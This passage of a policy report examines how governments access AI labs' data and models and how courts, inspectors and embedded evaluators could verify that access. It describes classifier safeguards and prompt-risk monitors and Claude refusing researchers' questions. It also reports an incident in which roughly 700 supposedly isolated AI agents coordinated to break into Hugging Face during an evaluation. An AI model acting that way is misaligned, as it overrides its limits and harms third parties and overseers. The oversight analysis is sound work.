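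Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to switch it off. It didn't say why. The withdrawal worked rather like a canary, but only because people already knew from the leak how to interpret it.

Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused. It confirmed that Apple was challenging the government's power to issue such notices, but did not confirm anything the newspapers had reported about this one. The ruling did not decide whether the notice was lawful.

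The public learned about the first notice from a leak. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported, based on another leak, that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users' data.

Apple's transparency reports would not have revealed any of this. They do cover British surveillance warrants that arrive under a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Apple gave the number for the second half of 2025 only as 2,000–2,499, because British law also requires bands of 500. But none of the 17 categories of request in Apple's report covers orders to change a product. A secret order to build a way into a chatbot's stored conversations would also be missing from a lab's figures, because it isn't a request for any user's data.

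### Push notifications

Alerts that apps send to iPhones pass through Apple's servers, and those sent to most Android phones pass through Google's. Each app on each phone has a code, called a push token, that Apple or Google uses to deliver the alerts. An agency that obtains a token can ask the company which account it belongs to, and may then be able to identify someone who uses an otherwise anonymous messaging app.

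Senator Wyden's office received a tip in 2022 that governments were demanding push notification records from Apple and Google. When his staff asked about it, the companies replied that the US government had restricted what they could say. Wyden described this in a public letter to the Attorney General in December 2023. Apple then confirmed that the government had prohibited it from sharing any information, and said it would start reporting the requests now that the method was public.

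Apple began publishing figures on push-token requests. In the second half of 2025 it received 489, including 290 from Britain and 192 from the United States, and provided data in 332 cases. No court had to lift a ban before Apple could start publishing, because little about the practice was still secret once a senator had described it. Google said that its published totals had always included such requests, but readers could not have known this because Google had not listed them separately.

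Chatbot apps send push notifications too. If an agency used a push token to identify a ChatGPT user, the request would go to Apple or Google, so OpenAI would have no request to report.

### When there is nothing to count

Vodafone's 2014 disclosure report shows that a low count of state demands can be misleading. In Italy, where the authorities had to ask, the company counted more than 600,000 demands for communications data in a year. In countries where the authorities had permanent links into its network, it received no interception demands, so ranking countries by number of demands would have put some of the most heavily monitored networks at the bottom. In several other countries, including Egypt, India and Turkey, local law prohibited Vodafone from publishing interception figures.

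Google and Microsoft both deny that they give governments direct access to user data. Such a denial can be sincere but not cover access the company is unaware of. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data as it travelled between Google's data centres. Google had not agreed to this and had no request to count.

### When a lab goes to the police itself

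Labs also report users without being asked. US law requires them to report any child abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that forwards reports to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports, about 160 for every government request OpenAI received. Anthropic sent 15,079, most of which came from matching uploads against known images.

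Other referrals are voluntary. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers may pass a conversation to the police if they think a user is about to seriously hurt someone else. Anthropic says a recent change to its privacy policy adds "clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". A hostile post, *Anthropic’s new privacy policy* (2026), paraphrases the new clause as allowing disclosure whenever the company believes in good faith it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. If the paraphrase is accurate, the clause is broader than Anthropic's promise to require legal process except in emergencies. However, that promise covers only government requests, while the clause also covers disclosures the company volunteers.

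There is a good case for some of these referrals. The same post notes that families sued OpenAI after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because the company had reportedly closed the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. But no judge reviews a voluntary referral beforehand, and neither lab's transparency page gives the number of referrals outside child safety. If Pfefferkorn is right that the Stored Communications Act covers AI labs, they may legally volunteer conversations to the authorities only in certain situations, such as an emergency. Outsiders have no figures to check whether the labs follow that rule. If a referral leads the police to get a warrant for the rest of the account, the next transparency report will include the warrant but not the referral.

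## Government testing and use of AI models under agreements

Agencies need warrants to take what an owner hasn't agreed to hand over, so a government doesn't need a judge's approval when a lab gives it a model to test or sells it one to use. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Britain's judicial commissioners and the inspectors who work from lists of warrants may therefore never hear about the arrangement.

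It is usually reasonable for an agency to use an AI model without a judge's approval, as it does with spreadsheet software. But an agency can use a capable model to search millions of messages it already holds, or to break into computers. A surveillance court may have approved the rules for handling those messages without learning what the model did with them.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

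The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Most of it concerns the defence of government networks, but Section 3 deals with AI labs.

The order told several agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order doesn't give the threshold, so a lab can't tell from the text whether its model is covered and has to ask.

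The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a lab can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that the lab and the government choose together to get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put their number at roughly 100 in August and complained that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

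The order doesn't specify how the government accesses the model. This affects whether anyone can later check what the testers did, because the lab can log their prompts only if the model stays on its own servers. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, so the framework may specify the means of access and may ban testers from using the model for anything other than testing. But the administration has kept the framework secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to the document.

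Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit suing for records called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Such lawsuits are slow, and Protect Democracy's request has not yet produced the key documents.

Classifying the benchmark is reasonable because adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can detect. Even Hickok (2026), who is very critical of the order, accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. This justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the scores, but it is a weak reason to hide how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. De Mooy wants the government to publish those figures every year. She points out that export rules for encryption publicly stated the permitted key lengths for decades while the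 government's assessment methods stayed classified.

### A tester that could also use the model

The NSA protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs, so the agency that decides whether a model is dangerous may also want it for its own operations.

Suppose an NSA tester discovers that an unreleased model can break into a common brand of router. She might only record this as a test result, or she might also later pass the flaw to colleagues whose job is to break into routers abroad. The lab's log of her session would be the same in both cases, so even a complete log wouldn't show whether the agency had used the model only for testing.

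Some of what the testers find presumably gets fixed. The order also creates a clearinghouse where the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA work with companies to find flaws and distribute patches. The government has a separate process for deciding which flaws to report to manufacturers and which to keep for its own use, but those decisions are classified.

Three days after the order, Trump issued a related memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also directs the NSA and others to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support.

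A lab might welcome that support, since foreign spies would like to steal its model weights. But the support could also bring intelligence staff or their equipment close to the machines that store users' conversations. Because the lab would have invited them, there would be no warrant and no request to count in a transparency report.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Commerce Department was testing models by agreement well before the order. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier labs. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that reportedly cover versions of their models with safeguards reduced or disabled.

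Testers have a good reason to want a model's safeguards turned off. If the model refuses to write malicious code, the tester learns that the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

A version without safeguards is also the one an overseer should track most carefully. If a copy stays on a government computer after the tests, officials could use it for tasks that the public version would refuse. The lab would have to take the testers' word that they had deleted it. Testing on the lab's own servers avoids this problem because the lab can switch off the testers' account.

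The centre used to publish assessments of models. Hickok and De Mooy both refer to reports that, within days of the June order, the administration asked it to stop.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story presents this as a threat to the centre's independence.

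An informal reporting line to the White House would make the centre harder to oversee, even if the White House never interfered with a test result. Congressional committees and the Commerce Department's inspector general are used to asking the department for its files, but an instruction given by phone may leave no file. Some White House offices are also exempt from freedom of information requests, and presidents often claim that their staff's conversations are privileged.

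### How voluntary is the testing?

The testing is formally voluntary. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a licensing or permit requirement, so a lab that refuses access doesn't violate it. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

But the government had other ways to stop a model. In the same month, it used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to De Mooy, the company's frontier models were unavailable for 19 days. Universities, banks and hospitals that had built services on them learned that a government decision could cut them off from an important supplier without warning.

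Labs had also seen the Pentagon threaten Anthropic for refusing its contract terms. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept them. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to supply its models without restrictions. De Mooy thinks labs probably expect that resisting a review would harm them more than complying.

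The evidence of pressure on labs is mostly circumstantial, and they have other reasons to cooperate. A lab can advertise that its model has passed a federal security review, for example. Anthropic also briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company in April, two months before the order. But Anthropic was fighting the supply chain label in court at the time, so goodwill may not have been its only motive.

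Informal pressure may also leave an inspector with fewer records than a formal order would. When the government compels a company to act, it usually has to issue a document, which the company can challenge in court. Anthropic challenged the supply chain label this way, and the government had to file the memos behind it. If a lab gives in after a phone call, there is no order to challenge and perhaps no record of why the lab changed its position.

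De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of a few defined decisions, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and that the lab be free to release the model if the deadline passes without a decision. Her main concern is fairness to developers, but the rules would also help inspectors because each review would leave a dated document.

### The British institute's access

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also depends on the labs' agreement. It has no legal power to demand a model, so when it lacked access to a new Anthropic model, it could not compel the company to provide it.

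The institute is a civilian body, though it works with the security agencies. It has published test results for named models. A House of Commons committee can question its director, and the National Audit Office can examine its spending. Anyone can send the department a freedom of information request, but the department can refuse these requests on grounds of national security or commercial secrecy.

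American policy may limit what the institute can test. Conner's open questions include whether the secret US framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British access would depend partly on a document that British MPs can't read.

### What OpenAI can see at the Pentagon

A government may test a model for a few weeks but use it as a customer for years and on real data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supplied models for the Pentagon's classified work, but with very different views of what the department does with them.

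OpenAI says it can verify compliance with the limits itself because it has staff with security clearances and keeps its models on cloud servers. The safeguards it runs there include classifiers, programs that check prompts or the model's answers for forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them. The company did not agree to supply a version without safeguards or one that runs on devices in the field. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. It also reads the contract as requiring the department to follow surveillance law as it stood in early 2026, even if Congress later loosens the law.

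If this works as described, an inspector should have two sets of records to compare. OpenAI's published terms don't specify who keeps usage logs or for how long, so the company's logs may be less complete than its statements about independent verification suggest.

Classifiers also can't detect everything that determines whether a use breaks the contract. The contract bans "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Suppose an analyst uploads 5,000 phone identifiers with times and places and asks which phones were at the same address on Sunday mornings. A classifier might identify this as possible surveillance, but the prompt may not show whether the phones belong to Americans, where the data came from or why the analyst wants the answer.

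An OpenAI employee makes a similar point in a personal essay on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. If a tax agency used AI agents to audit people, an agent might not be able to tell that its superiors had chosen a particular person for political reasons. The employee is still fairly hopeful about the Pentagon deal, because mass surveillance takes so many queries that safeguards could miss many of them and still prevent it. That is a good argument, but it doesn't help much if the department wants to watch a single person, such as a senator.

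In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so he isn't neutral, but he has experience supplying models to the same customer.

The public can't verify what OpenAI finds, even if OpenAI can check how the department uses its models. An engineer who saw a violation on a classified system could report it to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but would risk prosecution by telling a newspaper. OpenAI could cancel the contract without being able to explain why. It can at least disclose who its customers are, and according to Windows on Theory, its leadership has promised to announce if it starts working with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

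OpenAI's safeguards cover only its own models. The department buys from several labs, so an analyst whose request gets blocked could try another supplier's model.

### What Anthropic can see at the Pentagon

Anthropic's arrangement became public in unusual detail because the company sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 27 August. It describes how the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025.

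Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and the department uses it through partner platforms. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before approving it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Once the model is in use, the company can't change it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department decides when to install the new one.

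Anthropic's rules for the department allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin described these rules as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. Anthropic could therefore have learned of a violation only from somebody else.

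The evidence that Anthropic lacks access is largely a sworn statement by its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which the government did not dispute. Anthropic's account is much more convincing than an ordinary company statement because the two sides were opponents in court. Agreement between a state and an operator usually proves little, since both may want to hide the same thing. The Pentagon had originally argued that Anthropic might have a backdoor into its systems, so it had a strong reason to produce evidence of one. It had also started an audit to look for intrusions, but it didn't claim that the audit had found any.

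A monitoring program in Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. An inspector with access to the department's systems could start with the highest-scoring prompts, which would be much quicker than reading a random sample. The inspector would still have to rely on the state's records alone, as happens whenever an operator can't see the state's access to its model.

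The Pentagon also warned in its memo that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Lin noted that the department tests each model before using it and had not explained why those tests would miss such problems. Tests might well miss a carefully hidden loyalty, but that risk applies to every lab's models.

### Two courts and two supply chain laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

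In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not first given it a proper chance to respond. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and an American company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit this definition.

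The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in this second case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even without bad intentions.

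The majority relied partly on an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions, a problem Anthropic had worked with the government to fix. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates.

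The rulings don't strictly contradict each other. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not reject Lin's reading of the other law. But the Pentagon needs only one valid law to exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings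 in three major cases since 2018.

Both cases are about whether the government could exclude Anthropic, so neither court had to establish whether the department had kept to the ban on mass surveillance while using Claude.

### Who could demand the usage records

Existing overseers could, in principle, request the records of each arrangement. The table is based on their general powers because none of the published documents gives an outside body a specific right to the logs.

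| Arrangement | Who holds usage records | Who could demand them |
|---|---|---|
| NSA-led review under the order | The NSA, and the lab if the model runs on its servers | The congressional intelligence and armed services committees; the NSA's and Pentagon's inspectors general |
| Commerce Department testing | The centre, and the lab if the model runs on its servers | The committees that oversee the department; its inspector general; Congress's auditors |
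| OpenAI at the Pentagon | The department, and OpenAI as far as its safeguards log prompts | The armed services committees; the Pentagon's inspector general |
| Claude Gov at the Pentagon | The department, and perhaps its cloud contractors | The same committees and inspector general |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | The institute, and the lab if the model runs on its servers | A Commons committee and the National Audit Office, though a minister may resist |

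No court has a standing role in any of these arrangements. A judge could order an agency or a lab to produce logs in a contract dispute, a criminal case or a freedom of information lawsuit, but only after someone brought the case. People whose data the department ran through a model would rarely know they had a reason to sue. The surveillance court could ask questions if an agency used a model on data collected under the court's orders, but only about that data.

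Inspectors general have the most useful powers here. The Pentagon's inspector general can read the department's records and subpoena documents from companies, so he could compare the department's account of its use of OpenAI's models with OpenAI's logs. The defence secretary can block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or operational plans if he decides national security requires it, but Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

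Hickok complains that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Congress could still request an audit, but it may not know what to ask for. Receiving a list of the models reviewed first would make the request easier.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI lab. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, welcoming the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

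Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business. But he thinks a supplier of critical technology creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses, because an officer needs to know before an operation starts whether the software will work. The D.C. Circuit majority shared this concern.

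On this view, "all lawful purposes" is a real limit because the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the Pentagon's own directives still apply, and inspectors general, congressional committees and courts already exist to enforce them. A lab that adds its own restrictions is replacing these bodies' judgement with that of unelected people.

Critics reply that the law hasn't kept up with what models can do. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". An official may break no law by using a model to analyse location data that the agency bought legally, so an overseer who checks only for illegality might find nothing wrong.

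They also object to how the government treats a supplier that says no. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled security threats. Anthropic makes much the same argument in its request for a rehearing, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

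The government is right that a lab should not run military operations. But its argument relies on existing overseers to catch unlawful use, and they can do this only if they see reliable records of what the Pentagon did. Someone could accept that the Pentagon should choose among all lawful uses and still want an outsider to read the logs, because an independent check wouldn't give Anthropic or OpenAI a veto.

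The dispute may also make labs less willing to ask how the Pentagon uses their models. In its memo, the Pentagon counted it against Anthropic that the company's leadership had questioned Claude's use during an active military operation. An unnamed executive had raised the matter with a software supplier, and Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Lin ruled that asking "probing questions" doesn't make a company an adversary. But the D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over an overseas operation, apparently the same one, as a reason to doubt that Claude would perform as expected. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a lab that asks such questions could lose its contract.

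## What auditors and embedded assessors can see inside AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have started letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, on company-provided equipment, to check whether their models are safe. None of the published terms for this work include examining what governments do with the models. But these evaluators get closer to a lab's records than a surveillance judge or a member of Parliament does, so they might come across state access that other outsiders would miss.

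The records that could show state access are spread among a lab's lawyers, its engineers and the staff who deal with government customers. An evaluator who can't open any of these records might still hear about state access from an employee.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors".

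Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will give them selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data and records of suspicious behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample copies of the model saved at different stages of the run and records of what the model did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the monitoring systems.

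Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff get a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, plus selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

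The fourth assessor, Goodfire, makes tools for analysing what happens inside a model as it runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

These assessors will mostly see records of what models did. Apollo or METR might find an attempt by a model to copy its own weights to another machine in the monitoring records. But if an engineer copied the weights for an intelligence agency, that might not appear in those records, because the monitoring covers the model and not the staff. Transluce's terms mention neither government requests nor logs of who opened users' conversations.

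Source code is the one promising item on OpenAI's general list of what assessors may get, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. Yahoo's security team found the email-scanning program because it could look at the company's systems, and an assessor who read the code behind ChatGPT might find something similar. But OpenAI chooses the resources to suit each assessment, and an assessor studying a training run doesn't need the code that stores users' chats.

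### An employee who knows something

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that an agency has taken a copy of an unreleased model, and wants to tell Apollo. Her ability to do so depends partly on whether OpenAI has approved her for interviews. If it hasn't, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would then know that she was reporting on it.

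Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, even if OpenAI has approved her, unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the company calls an attestation. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees get things wrong and an engineer could mistake an ordinary safety test for a secret handover. But it puts Apollo in much the same position as IPCO's inspectors in the Agent X case, who dropped a correct finding when MI5 denied it.

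Unlike those inspectors, Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this openness about its working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but probably not that the statement was about an intelligence agency.

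OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce faces similar redactions and can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can go directly to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access.

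### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, and notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing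 OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Transluce's and Apollo's own announcements support much of the criticism.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

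Keeping the September promise in full might not make much difference to verifying state access. METR's standard, which Mother Jones quotes, is the access that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An employee who studies model behaviour has no reason to see the legal department's register of government requests. Yahoo reportedly didn't even tell its head of security about the email scanning.

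Access to a lab's Slack messages would probably help an assessor more than access to a bigger set of models. People complain to each other about strange instructions and ask who gave an unfamiliar account its permissions, so searching their messages might turn up a lead. But anyone trying to keep an arrangement with an agency secret would presumably avoid discussing it there.

### Anthropic's three tiers

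Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like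 access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

The exceptions matter most for state access. NDTV's version of the story says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture "will remain off limits". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, apparently an earlier version, instead says that Anthropic can remove similar categories of information from METR's reports.

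If CNA's account is right, METR's staff might see a file about a government demand but have to leave it out of their report, whereas if NDTV's is right, they couldn't open the file at all. Government demands go to a company's lawyers, so much of what Anthropic writes about them could count as privileged. The register might not be privileged, because a list of requests and dates isn't legal advice, but Anthropic could still refuse to show it to METR. The company could also treat a log of who opened users' conversations as customer data.

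METR's six employees also can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't see it either. They could read Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon if the company let them, but they couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts.

Both labs sought more control over publication than they got. In early October they wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story. Anthropic denied that this accurately described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources mentioned a proposal to have lab employees observe the embedded teams at work. If a lab adopted it, employees would struggle to tell an evaluator anything sensitive in private.

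### Who pays the evaluator

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although labs give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for the pilot either.

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has different terms. Accenture will do the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and Anthropic will pay for it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years.

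Government funding would make a safety evaluator less dependent on the lab, but it would create a new conflict of interest in checks on state access, because the agency under scrutiny could belong to the government paying for the check. Accenture may already have a milder version of this conflict. Anthropic notes as a caveat that Accenture helps governments deploy AI, and a firm with government clients might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses those clients.

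### What METR found in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. The company first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones.

METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To read all the messages and files themselves during their time on site, the three investigators would have had to get through about eight a minute for eight hours a day.

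They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details, were overconfident or were wrong. An inspector reading a lab's access logs would have the same problem, since a busy chatbot produces far more log lines in a day than she could read in a year.

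The investigators already knew that an attack had taken place and roughly when, and OpenAI had kept the agents' messages. Somebody looking for secret state access would probably have neither advantage. Six days is enough to reconstruct a known event from good records, but much too short to search a whole lab for an event that may never have happened.

### How METR caught a public report understating the facts

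METR's longest published investigation at Anthropic is separate from the embedded programme. From August to October, a small team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees over 11 weeks, but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

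METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to verification because it checked a published report against a private version and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

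The same approach would work for state access. Anthropic reported two government requests for content in the second half of 2025. An assessor with the right permissions could check that figure against the register and ask which requests it left out, such as demands that went to a business customer first. Nobody has announced such a check at either lab.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and had the right to reveal that redactions existed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive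 and would help other developers go faster.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused. The committee's chair replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for keeping the material from the public but asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. The dispute is about research speed, and the only obstacle is commercial. If an assessor's unredacted report described what British or American intelligence did at a lab, the committee would also have to overcome official secrecy.

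### What a secrecy order does to an assessor

A lab that wanted to show an assessor everything might not be allowed to. A lab that receives an FBI national security letter with a secrecy order can tell only its lawyers, the people it needs to carry out the request, and anyone else the FBI permits. An assessor from METR or Apollo normally isn't the lab's lawyer and doesn't help it answer the FBI, so showing her the letter without the FBI's permission could break the law, even if she had signed a confidentiality agreement with the lab.

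The lab could give her a version of the register without the secret entries. She could then check ordinary warrants and subpoenas, which would be worth doing. But she could not tell whether the lab had removed an entry because of a secrecy order or because the access was illegal.

Classified work is similar. An embedded assessor without a security clearance can't join OpenAI's cleared staff on the Pentagon deployment, even if OpenAI wants her to. The terms Transluce published don't provide for cleared staff.

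### The four levels of assurance

In January 2026, before any of these programmes existed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI lab deserves. The auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her at the lower levels and takes less for granted at the higher ones. The paper is about safety and security, but an example about state access shows how the levels differ. Suppose a lab claims it answered exactly 30 government requests last year.

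**AAL-1** describes the best of what evaluators were already doing when the paper came out. The auditor looks mainly at a particular AI system and relies on the company's information. She would probably have to accept the figure of 30, if she came across it at all.

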